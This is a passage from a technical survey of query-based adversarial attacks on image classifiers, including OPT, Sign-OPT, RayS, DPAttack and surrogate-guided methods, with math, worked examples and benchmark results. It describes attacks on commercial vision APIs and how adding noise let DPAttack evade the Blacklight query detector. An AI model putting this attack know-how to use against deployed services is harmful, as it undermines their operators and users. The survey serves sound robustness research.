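$$g(\theta) = \min\Big\{\lambda > 0 : c\Big(x_0 + \lambda\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big) \neq c(x_0)\Big\}.$$

In a targeted attack, the condition is that the label equals the chosen class. The label is a step function, which gives an optimizer no direction to move in, but the distance $g$ usually changes gradually as the ray turns. This can be true even when the classifier has no gradient. Cheng and colleagues also attacked a set of gradient-boosted decision trees and found imperceptible changes within 30,000 queries.

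A two-dimensional case shows how it works. Put the original at (0,0) and let the boundary be the line $x + 2y = 4$, with wrong labels beyond it. The ray in direction (1,0) meets the line at a distance of 4, and the ray in direction (0,1) meets it at 2. In general

$$g(\theta) = \frac{4\,\|\theta\|}{\theta_1 + 2\theta_2},$$

as long as the denominator is positive; otherwise the ray never reaches the line. The shortest ray has direction (1,2), at right angles to the line, and a length of about 1.79.

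The attacker doesn't know this formula but can measure $g$ by binary search. For example, if the label in the direction (1, 0.1) is correct at distance 0 and wrong at distance 4, the attacker queries at 2 (correct), 3 (correct), 3.5 (wrong), and so on. After 12 queries the remaining interval is shorter than 0.001, and the distance is 3.350.

To decide which way to turn the ray, OPT uses the same kind of estimator as a score-based attack, with the distance in place of the margin:

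$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{g(\theta+\beta u_i)-g(\theta)}{\beta}\,u_i .$$

Cheng and colleagues use $q = 20$ random directions and $\beta = 0.005$. Because the slope estimate divides by $\beta$, an error of 0.001 in one distance becomes an error of 0.2 in the slope, so the distances have to be precise. OPT saves some queries by starting each search near the previous distance and moving in or out by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two points. But at a dozen queries per distance, one estimate from 20 directions still takes about 240 queries, and choosing the step length requires additional queries.

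On ResNet-50 with ImageNet images, OPT's untargeted attack reached an average L2 distance of 4.71 after 127,086 queries and 3.11 after 237,342. The Boundary Attack reached 5.98 after 123,407 queries and 3.77 after 260,797. OPT's advantage was larger on MNIST, where it reached 1.05 after 51,683 queries and the Boundary Attack reached 1.11 after 143,357. On CIFAR-10, OPT reached 0.145 after 133,662 queries and the Boundary Attack reached 0.150 after 220,144. These figures are average distances, not success rates within a set distance limit.

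### Sign-OPT: one query instead of a dozen

A year later, Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, kept the distance $g$ but stopped measuring it for every test direction. Their attack only checks whether the new ray is shorter than the current one, which takes one query at the current distance:

$$\text{sign}\big(g(\theta+\epsilon u)-g(\theta)\big) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the label at distance } g(\theta) \text{ along } \theta+\epsilon u \text{ is wrong} \\ +1 & \text{if it is still correct.}\end{cases}$$

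In the example, the current ray is (1,0) with distance 4. The point at distance 4 along (1, 0.1) is about (3.98, 0.40). There $x + 2y$ is 4.78, which is more than 4, so the label is wrong and the new ray must already have crossed the boundary. One query shows that the new direction is better, while finding out how much better took 12. (A correct label is slightly less conclusive, because the ray could have left the bagel region and re-entered it.)

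Sign-OPT collects 200 such signs and averages the directions, weighted by sign. It then turns the ray the opposite way from this average, since a minus sign marks an improvement, and measures the new distance by binary search. The previous section's formulas for labels and exact scores allow a comparison with OPT's exact slopes. For a picture with 150,528 values and a flat boundary, 200 signs take 200 queries and give a cosine of 0.029 with the best direction, while 20 exact slopes take about 240 queries and give 0.012.

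Cheng and colleagues compared the attacks on 100 examples per dataset. The table shows the typical L2 distance they found for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, and the share of those attacks that reached a distance below 3.0.

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.63 (0%) | 17.40 (16.6%) | 4.62 (41.6%) |
| OPT | 83.85 (2%) | 16.77 (14%) | 4.27 (34%) |
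| Sign-OPT | 23.19 (8%) | 2.99 (50%) | 1.21 (90%) |

The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack reached 1.51 with an 80% success rate, so with enough queries Sign-OPT did better than an attack with full access to the model. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 0.5, the success rate within 12,000 queries was 95% for Sign-OPT and 61% for OPT. On MNIST with a limit of 1.5, it was 94% for Sign-OPT and 36% for OPT within 14,000 queries.

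Sign-OPT's lead over the Boundary Attack may be exaggerated. In the HopSkipJump paper, the Boundary Attack's median distance on the same type of network was 2.71 after 20,000 queries, far below the 17.40 here. Cheng and colleagues found that Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump needed similar numbers of queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first and Sign-OPT sometimes ended closer to the original. The similarity makes sense because both attacks average random directions according to the labels near a boundary point.

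They also tried a variant, SVM-OPT, which looks for a single vector that agrees with all 200 signs, but it performed almost the same. Their convergence proof gives less assurance than the experiments do. It bounds the remaining slope by a term that shrinks with the number of iterations and another proportional to $d/\sqrt{Q}$, where $Q$ is the number of signs per estimate. With $Q$ fixed at 200, more iterations don't shrink the second term.

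### RayS: every pixel up or down

OPT and Sign-OPT were designed for L2 distance. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker can change every other value by the same amount without increasing it. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) therefore searches only directions made of plus and minus signs. Moving an L-infinity distance of $r$ along such a ray raises or lowers every pixel value by $r$. An image with $d$ pixel values has $2^d$ of these directions, and RayS explores them by flipping signs, without estimating a slope.

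The attack starts with a direction of all plus signs and measures the radius $r$ at which the label changes. It then flips one sign and queries the new direction at the current best radius. If the label is still correct, RayS discards the flip after this one query. If the label is wrong, the new direction reaches a label change at or within that radius, and RayS uses binary search to find the new radius.

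Suppose the decision boundary is $w \cdot x = 1$ with $w = (3, 1, -2, 0.5)$, the original input is at zero, and the classifier gives a wrong label wherever $w \cdot x \ge 1$. A ray along a sign vector $s$ with $w \cdot s > 0$ meets the boundary at radius $1/(w \cdot s)$.

| Signs tried | $w \cdot s$ | $w \cdot x$ at the best radius so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 2.5 | – | start, radius 0.4 |
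| − + + + | −3.5 | −1.4 | label correct, discard |
| + − + + | 0.5 | 0.2 | label correct, discard |
| + + − + | 6.5 | 2.6 | label wrong, new radius 1/6.5 ≈ 0.154 |
| + + − − | 5.5 | 0.85 | label correct, discard |

Only the third flip helps. It raises $w \cdot s$ to 6.5, the sum of the absolute weights, which is the largest value any sign vector can give. For any flat boundary that the first ray reaches, a flip helps exactly when it corrects a wrong sign, so one pass through all the values finds the best direction.

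For a photograph of 150,528 values, one pass would take at least 150,528 queries. RayS therefore flips blocks of consecutive values, starting with the whole picture, then halves, then quarters, and so on. After 1,023 checks it has worked down to 512 blocks of 294 values each. This works because neighbouring pixels often need the same sign, though a block can contain values that need different signs. In the small example, flipping the last two signs together gives $w \cdot s = 5.5$, because the gain from the third value is partly lost on the fourth.

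Chen and Gu tested untargeted L-infinity attacks on 1,000 correctly classified pictures from each dataset, with at most 10,000 queries per picture. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the median number of queries for successful attacks.

| Attack | MNIST, limit 0.3 | CIFAR-10, limit 0.031 | ImageNet, ResNet-50, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 20.9% (2,617) | 31.0% (1,531) | 14.2% (656) |
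| Sign-OPT | 62.8% (3,188) | 60.1% (1,649) | 36.0% (2,434) |
| HopSkipJump | 91.2% (154) | 99.7% (714) | 19.9% (183) |
| RayS | 100% (47) | 99.8% (344) | 99.8% (296) |

The median query counts are comparable only where the success rates are similar. HopSkipJump's median of 183 queries on ImageNet covers only the fifth of the images on which it succeeded, which were the easiest for it. That success rate is suspiciously low, because the HopSkipJump paper reported a median L-infinity distance of 0.017 on ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of its attacks would have met a limit of 0.05. The implementation or its settings probably explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, where HopSkipJump worked well, RayS needed about half as many queries.

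RayS still succeeded on nearly every ImageNet photograph using only labels, typically within 300 queries, and this result doesn't depend on comparison with a weak competitor. Suya and colleagues' 20% success rate for label-only attacks therefore can't be used as a general estimate of how well hard labels protect a classifier.

RayS is also well suited to attacking services that accept only ordinary image files. Rounding in these files erases HopSkipJump's tiny test changes, but RayS's changes are large enough to survive it. RayS tests a flip by moving each affected pixel value from one side of the original to the other, which at a radius of 0.05 changes the value by about 25 levels.

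### Looking ahead, with and without surrogates

Sign-OPT improved the estimate of which way to turn the ray but still turned it by ordinary gradient descent. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, December 2025) introduced ARS-OPT, an attack that instead updates the ray with an adaptation of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which uses momentum from earlier steps.

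ARS-OPT keeps the current direction $\theta_t$ and a second direction $m_t$, which accumulates past updates. In each iteration it first mixes them into a "lookahead" direction,

$$\tilde\theta_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\theta_t + \alpha_t m_t,$$

and collects signs there, as Sign-OPT does. The signs give an estimated direction of change. The attacker then measures how steeply the distance changes along it, using binary searches, and updates both $\theta$ and $m$. The signs recover only a small part of the full gradient. With 200 directions and 150,528 values, the measured part is on average about 1/1,180 of the true gradient, so the update of $m$ multiplies it by 1,180 to correct the average. (It multiplies the noise too.)

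Xu and colleagues prove that an idealized version approaches the optimum at a rate of $1/T^2$ after $T$ iterations, compared with $(\ln T)/T$ for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that the distance $g$ is a smooth and convex function of $\theta$. Convexity means that the value halfway between two points is never above the average of their values, which fails in the two-dimensional example. The direction (10, 0) has a distance of 4 and (0, 1) has a distance of 2. Their midpoint, (5, 0.5), points the same way as (1, 0.1) and so has a distance of 3.35, above the average of 3. More generally, $g$ depends only on the direction of $\theta$, not its length, so it cannot be convex around any direction that a small turn would still improve. The theorem may have guided the design, but the evidence that the attack works comes from the experiments.

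The table gives mean L2 distances for 1,000 ImageNet photographs on two networks, Inception-v4 and the newer Swin Transformer. "Subspace" means the attack draws its random directions from 9,408 dimensions instead of the full space. The networks take input images of different sizes, so their distances are not directly comparable.

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted, 4,000 / 10,000 queries | Swin, untargeted, 4,000 / 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 queries | Swin, targeted, 20,000 queries |
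|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 23.27 / 8.79 | 26.41 / 9.90 | 16.28 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 24.24 / 9.30 | 20.04 / 7.21 | 12.69 | 6.96 |
| QEBA (subspace) | 8.08 / 3.66 | 16.99 / 7.02 | 9.25 | 8.91 |
| ARS-OPT, subspace | 10.38 / 3.92 | 10.61 / 3.99 | 7.38 | 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 4.41 / 3.05 | 6.11 / 3.23 | 12.32 | 6.90 |

Momentum did not help in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, where ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT at both budgets. It helped on Swin, and most in targeted attacks. Searching fewer dimensions made a larger difference than momentum in most comparisons. QEBA, from 2020, still did better than the subspace version of ARS-OPT in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4.

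PARS-OPT builds on Prior-OPT, an earlier ray search guided by surrogate models. For each surrogate, the attacker finds where the current ray crosses the surrogate's boundary, without querying the target. The gradient of the surrogate's margin at that point gives a direction in which to turn the ray. PARS-OPT adds this direction to the random ones and measures on the target how much it changes the distance, so an unhelpful direction gets little weight.

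With two surrogates, PARS-OPT had the smallest untargeted distances in the table. The choice of surrogate mattered. Against Swin with 2,000 queries, the mean distance was 41.91 without surrogates, 29.26 with a ResNet-50, and 12.73 when a second surrogate closer in design to Swin was added. In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, the surrogates hardly improved on plain ARS-OPT, and the subspace version without surrogates did best.

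Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text descriptions. They counted an untargeted attack as successful if the L2 distance was below $\sqrt{0.001\,d}$, an average change of about eight brightness steps per value. Within 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of pictures, ARS-OPT on 30.7% and PARS-OPT with two surrogates on 78.8%.

### Sign-flipping as a search for the gradient's sign

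In the RayS example, the best direction had the same signs as the gradient, $w$. FGSM follows exactly these signs, but computing them requires the model itself. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) argues that sign-flipping attacks approximate the same vector of signs from labels alone.

Their first theorem concerns directions drawn at random. For a CIFAR-10 picture of 3,072 values, they calculate that a 50% chance of getting a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient takes about 15 trillion draws, a figure that depends on a constant they set to 1. If the gradient is spread evenly over the picture, a normal approximation gives about 47 million draws, which is still too many to be practical. RayS keeps every useful flip instead of drawing directions at random, and on a flat boundary a single pass of 3,072 checks would recover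 all the signs.

The second theorem is closer to the actual attack. It bounds how well the final direction $s$ of block-wise RayS agrees with the gradient's signs:

$$\text{sign}(\nabla \mathcal{L}) \cdot s \;\ge\; \frac{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|_1}{G_{\max}}\,(1-\varpi).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss, $\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradient values, $G_{\max}$ is an upper bound on each of them, and $\varpi$ is the sum of the errors from choosing the wrong block at each level. The left side is the number of matching signs minus the number of mismatches. For $w = (3, 1, -2, 0.5)$ and no errors, the lower bound is 6.5/3, or about 2.2, while the search reached the maximum of 4. Liu and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that the number of dimensions and the accumulated selection errors slow these attacks. They also cite earlier findings that the signs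 of the largest 20–30% of gradient values are enough for success rates above 70%.

Their own attack, DPAttack, addresses both problems. To get a better starting direction, it adds noise in the frequency representation that JPEG files use, with more noise in the frequencies that vary most within the photograph, and keeps only the signs of the resulting change. Generating this direction takes no queries. On ResNet-50 its median L-infinity radius was 0.069, compared with 0.533 for the all-plus start of RayS. The search then flips groups of values without splitting any stretch that has the same sign in the starting direction. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, a photograph has about 11,000 such stretches to search instead of roughly 150,000 values.

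The assumptions behind these choices have weaker support than the results. The initialization assumes that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in the picture. For ResNet-50, the correlation between the two was only 0.03 in the brightness channel, where networks are most sensitive. The grouping assumes that neighbouring gradient signs agree, but Liu and colleagues found that in convolutional networks the signs of the largest gradients change almost from pixel to pixel. Still, when they replaced the grouping with plain halving, the attack's success rate within 500 queries fell from 85.5% to 77.0% on a vision transformer, and from 50.5% to 37.0% on an adversarially trained network.

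The next table gives the success rates of untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 for 200 ImageNet photographs with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. ADBA is a successor to RayS that tests two flips at the same radius and compares them without measuring each one precisely.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
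| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% |

This version of DPAttack uses about 15 queries per picture to choose a block size. A version with a fixed size succeeded on 37% of pictures within 10 queries, although the researchers picked that size because it had performed best across query budgets. By 5,000 queries all the attacks in the table succeeded on every picture, so recent progress has mainly been in reducing the number of queries an attacker needs.

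Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services with ImageNet photographs, using ADBA for comparison. The table gives success rates, with the median number of queries for successful attacks in brackets.

| Service | ADBA, limit 0.05 | DPAttack, limit 0.05 | ADBA, limit 0.1 | DPAttack, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% (61) | 100% (23) | 99% (41) | 100% (16) |
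| Google Cloud Vision | 53% (26) | 100% (21) | 68% (24) | 100% (15) |
| Tencent | 33% (25) | 75% (23) | 56% (33) | 97% (17) |
| Baidu | 65% (25) | 90% (21) | 80% (24) | 99% (16) |

Even at OWASP's example rate of one query per minute, 23 queries take less than half an hour. The success rates need some caution, however, because labelling services have many overlapping labels. A change in the top label from "bagel" to "bread" may count as a success, even though few customers would call it an error. A limit of 0.1 also allows changes of up to 25 brightness steps, which can be visible.

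Fewer queries also give a monitoring system less to detect. When Liu and colleagues allowed 100 queries against a vision transformer, Blacklight, which looks for suspiciously similar queries, detected RayS and ADBA every time and DPAttack 76.5% of the time. After they added random noise to DPAttack's queries, Blacklight detected none of its attacks, and DPAttack succeeded on 43% of pictures.

### Where ray searches stall

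All these attacks can get stuck. Chen and Gu prove that, given enough queries, RayS ends at a direction that no single flip can improve, but on a curved boundary a much shorter ray may still exist. If two flips help only when made together, RayS misses them unless both values lie in the same block. OPT and Sign-OPT similarly stop improving when no small turn shortens the ray. In Xu and colleagues' targeted attacks on Swin, Sign-OPT's mean distance fell only from 21.84 to 19.95 between 15,000 and 20,000 queries, while ARS-OPT was already at 9.10 and still improving.

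Targeted attacks are harder for the sign-flipping methods. Nearly any ray that goes far enough leaves the bagel region, but very few pass through the region labelled "piano", so a search that starts from all plus signs has no distance to reduce. Sign-OPT and ARS-OPT avoid this by starting in the direction of a real picture of the target class. RayS handles only untargeted attacks. Liu and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work, citing narrower target regions and more strongly curved boundaries. The fastest results in this section are therefore little guide to the risk for a service whose attackers need one particular wrong answer. In targeted attacks, the subspace version of ARS-OPT needed 6,000 to 8,000 queries on Swin, and nearly 10,000 on Inception-v4, to bring the mean distance below the threshold used for CLIP.

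As with HopSkipJump, these attacks can't overcome adversarial training by making more queries. Chen and Gu gave RayS 40,000 queries per picture against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 0.031. The network still classified 54.0% of the pictures correctly, down from 87.4% without an attack. PGD, a white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps within the limit, left 50.6% correct. The RayS results levelled off after around 10,000 search steps, close to what an attack with full access could achieve. DPAttack did only slightly better than RayS on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, succeeding on 21.0% to 22.5% of pictures within 1,000 queries, compared with 20.5% for RayS.

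On three other defended networks, RayS found adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks had missed. One of these networks classified 75.3% of pictures correctly under PGD but only 46.9% under RayS. Chen and Gu explain that PGD follows a loss computed from the scores, which can be a poor guide to how close a picture is to the boundary. RayS compares the distances to the boundary directly, using only labels.

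## Combining returned labels with the attacker's own model

Label-only attacks use most of their queries to find which direction to change an image. An attacker who has a similar classifier can estimate that direction without querying the service. The attacker can download this surrogate model for free or train it on labels that the service returned. In both cases, the estimate comes from the surrogate's scores and gradients, which the operator cannot hide. The attacker needs the service only to check the estimate, and labels are enough for that.

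### Training a surrogate on returned labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers without knowing their architecture or training data. They used only the returned labels, in five steps:

1. Collect a small set of realistic inputs, for example ten pictures of each digit.
2. Choose a type of model that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for pictures.
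3. Query the target for the label of each input.
4. Train the surrogate on these inputs and labels.
5. Create a new input from each existing one, add it to the set, and return to step 3.

The new inputs in step 5 are

$$x' = x + \lambda\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla F_{c(x)}(x)\big),$$

where $F_{c(x)}$ is the surrogate's score for the label that the target returned, and $\lambda$ is a step of 0.1. The formula moves each picture in a direction in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, because those are the places where it most needs the target's answer. When the researchers queried random noise instead, the surrogate learned nothing useful.

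The set doubles each round, so 100 inputs become 6,400 after six rounds. To save queries, an attacker can stop the doubling and extend only a random selection of the inputs. Three doublings followed by three rounds of 400 new inputs would take 2,000 queries.

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack mainly on MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers for its customers and returned only labels. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits, and MetaMind built a classifier that was right 94.97% of the time. They started the attack with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The resulting surrogate classified only 67% of test digits correctly, yet when they used FGSM to alter 10,000 digits to fool the surrogate, MetaMind's classifier got 78.72% of them wrong. Starting from 150 real test digits instead raised this to 84.24%. Using logistic regression, a much simpler model, as the surrogate,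 they also fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google with 96.19% and 88.94% of their adversarial examples. They had created all three target models in their own accounts. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to other types of classifier.

The 6,400 training queries average less than one per altered digit. The attacks in the earlier sections have to start again with every picture, but one surrogate can be used for any number of pictures. A limit on queries per picture would therefore do little against this attack.

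The results depend heavily on the size limit, however. The MetaMind figures are for an L-infinity change of up to 0.3, or about 77 brightness steps. On another digit classifier, the success rate was 85.22% with a limit of 0.5 but only 22.35% with 0.25. The choice of surrogate also matters. Nine surrogate architectures gave success rates between 43% and 76% at a limit of 0.4, and the target's own architecture gave the highest. Papernot and colleagues call this influence limited, but a 33-point range would matter to an attacker.

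It is also unclear how well the method works on complex data. Each digit image has 784 pixel values and belongs to one of ten classes. On small pictures of 43 kinds of traffic sign, the success rate was 64% to 69%. The largest starting set there had 1,000 pictures, which six doublings turn into 64,000. Starting with ten photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, six doublings would produce 640,000, and the surrogate might still not be good enough. The attacker also had little control over which wrong answer the classifier gave. When the changes to the images were larger, MetaMind's classifier labelled most of the digits 4 or 8.

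### The Biased Boundary Attack: a surrogate as a hint

For photographs, it is easier to download a trained classifier. But adversarial examples made on one network often fail on another, especially in targeted attacks. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) tested a transfer attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using one Inception network as a surrogate for another. The attack succeeded on 7% of the photographs after 500 queries and on only 9% after 15,000. Repeating the attack rarely helps when the surrogate is wrong about a picture.

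Suya and colleagues call methods that combine a surrogate with queries "hybrid attacks". Some use the returned labels to improve the surrogate. Others use the surrogate to choose a starting point or suggest directions for a query attack.

The Biased Boundary Attack, which Brunner and colleagues introduced, belongs to the second kind. It changes the sideways step of the original Boundary Attack. Instead of a purely random direction $\eta$, the attacker tries

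$$(1-w)\,\eta + w\,\eta_s ,$$

where $\eta_s$ is the surrogate's gradient after removing the part that points towards or away from the original photograph. The weight $w$ sets how far the attacker trusts the surrogate. At $w = 0$ this is the ordinary Boundary Attack, and at $w = 1$ the step follows the surrogate alone. The attack still queries the target and discards any step that loses the wrong label, so a poor hint wastes queries but doesn't end the search.

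In the ImageNet test, with an L2 limit equivalent to about 13 brightness steps per value, the surrogate raised the success rate at 15,000 queries from 33% to 38%. Low-frequency noise without the surrogate raised it to 57%. When the changes were also concentrated where the current picture differed most from the original, the rate rose to 80%, and adding the surrogate raised it to 85%.

A better surrogate helped more. In a 2018 competition to attack defended classifiers with 1,000 queries per picture, Brunner and colleagues used two surrogates, one of them adversarially trained. The surrogates reduced the median distance by 37% compared with low-frequency noise alone.

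The main weakness is that the attacker has to choose $w$ in advance. A high value wastes queries if the surrogate is poor, but with a low value the attack makes little use of the surrogate even when it is good.

### Projecting the true direction onto the available ones

In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the target's labels to set the weight. Their attack, Prior-OPT, is the forerunner of PARS-OPT and extends Sign-OPT's search for the ray with the shortest distance $g(\theta)$. The true direction is the gradient $\nabla g$, the change in the ray's direction that increases this distance fastest, so the attacker moves the opposite way.

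The hint is the one that PARS-OPT also uses, taken from the surrogate's margin where the ray crosses the surrogate's boundary. To see why it works, let $\hat g(\theta)$ be the surrogate's boundary distance and $h(\theta,\lambda)$ its margin at distance $\lambda$ along the ray. At the boundary the margin is zero, so $h(\theta, \hat g(\theta)) = 0$, and differentiating this gives

$$\nabla \hat g(\theta) = -\frac{\nabla_\theta h}{\partial h/\partial\lambda}.$$

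The denominator is a single number, so the hint has the same direction as $\nabla_\theta h$, which the attacker can compute directly on the surrogate.

The attacker now has one hint and, in the standard setting, 199 random directions. After making them perpendicular to one another, call the hint $p$ and the random directions $u_1, \dots, u_{199}$, each of length 1. The best estimate that anyone can build from these directions is the projection of the true gradient onto their span:

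$$(\nabla g \cdot p)\,p + \sum_{j=1}^{199} (\nabla g \cdot u_j)\,u_j .$$

Each coefficient is the slope of the distance along one direction. Measuring all 200 precisely would take thousands of queries, so for the random directions Prior-OPT collects only signs, as Sign-OPT does, and adds up the signed directions to form a single direction $v$, scaled to length 1. It then measures two slopes precisely:

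$$\frac{g(\theta+\sigma p)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,p \;+\; \frac{g(\theta+\sigma v)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,v ,$$

where $\sigma$ is a small step. A useless hint gets almost no weight, and if the hint points the wrong way, its slope is negative and the formula reverses it. With several surrogates, the attacker measures one slope for each.

A variant, Prior-Sign-OPT, saves queries by skipping the binary searches and using only the sign of the hint's slope, as it does for random directions. As a result, a good hint gets no more weight than a random direction.

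### Why a cosine of 0.2 is worth thousands of queries

A hint with a cosine of 0.2 is 78 degrees away from the true direction. In 150,528 dimensions, that is better than a random guess, which is typically 89.85 degrees away, though it would be a bad guess in two dimensions.

Take the true direction as a vector of length 1 and split it into components along 150,528 perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem the squares of the components add up to 1, so a randomly chosen axis accounts for 1/150,528 of the total on average. The hint accounts for $0.2^2 = 0.04$, as much as 6,021 random axes together. An attacker with exact scores would therefore need about 6,000 random queries to get an equally good estimate. Labels reveal only signs, which raises the number by the factor $\pi/2$:

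$$B \approx \frac{\pi}{2} \times 0.04 \times 150{,}528 \approx 9{,}460 .$$

This assumes perpendicular random directions. With independent ones, the label formula used for HopSkipJump gives about 9,850.

The squares also add up when the attacker combines the hint with random directions. Ma and colleagues show that with 200 directions in total, one of them a hint with cosine $\alpha$, the average squared cosine of Prior-OPT's estimate is

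$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\,\frac{\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot 198 + 1}{d-1}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.2$ this gives a cosine of about 0.202, compared with 0.029 for 200 random directions alone. Prior-Sign-OPT would reach only 0.042. So for a single estimate, the hint helps the attacker far more than getting exact scores instead of labels would.

Checking the hint takes few queries. If each binary search takes 20 queries, measuring the two slopes precisely adds 40 to the 199 used for signs. Those 40 queries could instead test 40 more random directions, so checking the hint is the better use of them once the hint's cosine exceeds about 0.013. The attacker also gets a new hint from the surrogate each time the ray turns.

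A surrogate doesn't save 9,460 queries at every step of an attack, because an attacker without one would settle for rougher estimates that need fewer queries. The cosine of 0.2 is also only an example, and the actual value varies with the models, the picture and the stage of the attack.

### Query counts with and without a surrogate

Ma and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the mean L2 distance at fixed query budgets. The surrogate in the table is always a ResNet-50. ViT, Swin and GC ViT are vision transformers, which are designed differently from convolutional networks like ResNet.

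| Target and goal | Queries | Sign-OPT, no surrogate | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, untargeted | 2,000 / 10,000 | 21.24 / 4.75 | 18.73 / 3.02 | 7.10 / 2.16 |
| Swin, untargeted | 2,000 / 10,000 | 53.40 / 9.90 | 52.88 / 9.25 | 39.45 / 9.63 |
| ViT, untargeted | 2,000 / 10,000 | 25.29 / 4.57 | 27.95 / 4.85 | 22.70 / 5.20 |
| GC ViT, targeted | 8,000 / 20,000 | 22.16 / 13.19 | 20.83 / 12.59 | 20.31 / 12.92 |
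| ViT, targeted | 8,000 / 20,000 | 16.54 / 8.27 | 15.63 / 8.05 | 18.12 / 11.07 |

Against ResNet-101, a close relative of the surrogate, Prior-OPT reached a mean distance of 4.19 after 3,000 queries, while Sign-OPT was still at 4.75 after 10,000. The attacker can get by with even fewer queries by starting the ray at an adversarial example made on the surrogate. With this start, 94.6% of attacks had an average change of at most about eight brightness steps per value after 1,000 queries. Sign-OPT needed 10,000 queries to reach 95.9%.

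The savings were much smaller in targeted attacks. On GC ViT, Prior-Sign-OPT with two surrogates reached 13.32 after 15,000 queries, close to the 13.19 that Sign-OPT reached after 20,000. Prior-OPT with the same surrogates had a higher success rate after 5,000 queries, 24.7% against 8.5%, but by 20,000 both attacks had reached about 61%.

Ma and colleagues also tested the attack without random directions, so it could turn the ray only in directions derived from the surrogates. With two surrogates, targeted success on GC ViT reached 12.7% after 5,000 queries and did not improve over the next 15,000. Most of the full attack's eventual success therefore came from random directions and the target's labels.

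### When the hint fails

A surrogate that is too different from the target can be worse than none. After 10,000 queries in an untargeted attack on ViT, Prior-OPT with a ResNet-50 surrogate was further from the original photographs than Sign-OPT, which used no surrogate. With ConViT, which is a transformer like ViT, Prior-OPT's distance fell to 3.75. Part of the loss with ResNet-50 probably comes from measuring a nearly useless slope at every step, which would take about a sixth of the queries if each binary search used 20.

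A surrogate doesn't always need an architecture similar to the target's. CLIP was trained entirely differently from the ImageNet surrogates, yet a single ResNet-50 raised the success rate of untargeted attacks within 10,000 queries from 19.4% to 51.4%, and five surrogates raised it to 89.8%. The test included only photographs that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly. These results show high success rates against a very different model, so an operator can't assume that an unusual model is safe from surrogate-guided attacks, particularly if attackers can try several surrogates.

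In targeted attacks, there is also a risk that a ray reaching the target's "piano" region never enters the surrogate's. Prior-OPT then aims at whatever wrong class the surrogate assigns further along the ray, so the hint may concern a different boundary. This may explain why Prior-OPT did so badly in targeted attacks on ViT, where its 11.07 after 20,000 queries was worse than Sign-OPT's 10.13 after 15,000. Ma and colleagues suggest that when hints are weak, the binary searches don't help enough to justify the queries they use, which would favour Prior-Sign-OPT.

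Adversarial training changes the target's boundary, so a hint from an ordinary surrogate is likely to be less accurate. But attackers can train their surrogates adversarially too. Ma and colleagues did this in untargeted attacks on adversarially trained networks, and Prior-OPT with two such surrogates did best of the attacks they compared. Hints can therefore still help against an adversarially trained target, but the attacker has to find or train a more suitable surrogate.

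## Returning only the top k classes

Many commercial classifiers return a ranked list of the top k classes, with or without scores. How much either list hides depends mostly on which wrong class the attacker wants the classifier to return.

An untargeted attacker loses almost nothing when a service returns only the top five scores. As long as the classifier answers "bagel", the list includes both scores that make up the margin, which are bagel's and the runner-up's. Suya and colleagues point out that most untargeted score-based attacks need only the score of the correct class, so they work unchanged on top-k output, even when k is 1. A ranked list without scores hides much more. Bagel stays in first place until the picture reaches the decision boundary, so the attacker can't see the margin shrink before then.

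A targeted attacker who starts from the bagel photograph and wants the label "piano" won't find piano in either list. Its score of 0.00002 would have to grow about a thousandfold to push bakery, at 0.02083, out of fifth place. Until then, the attacker can't see whether a change to the image improves piano's score or rank.

### Starting from a picture of the target class

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, solved this problem by starting from a photograph of the target class. They defined three settings for an attacker who can query a service:

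- **Query-limited:** the attacker sees all the scores but can make only a limited number of queries.
- **Partial-information:** the attacker sees the scores of the top k classes.
- **Label-only:** the attacker sees the names of the top k classes in order, without scores. This covers ranked lists as well as hard-label output, which is the case k = 1.

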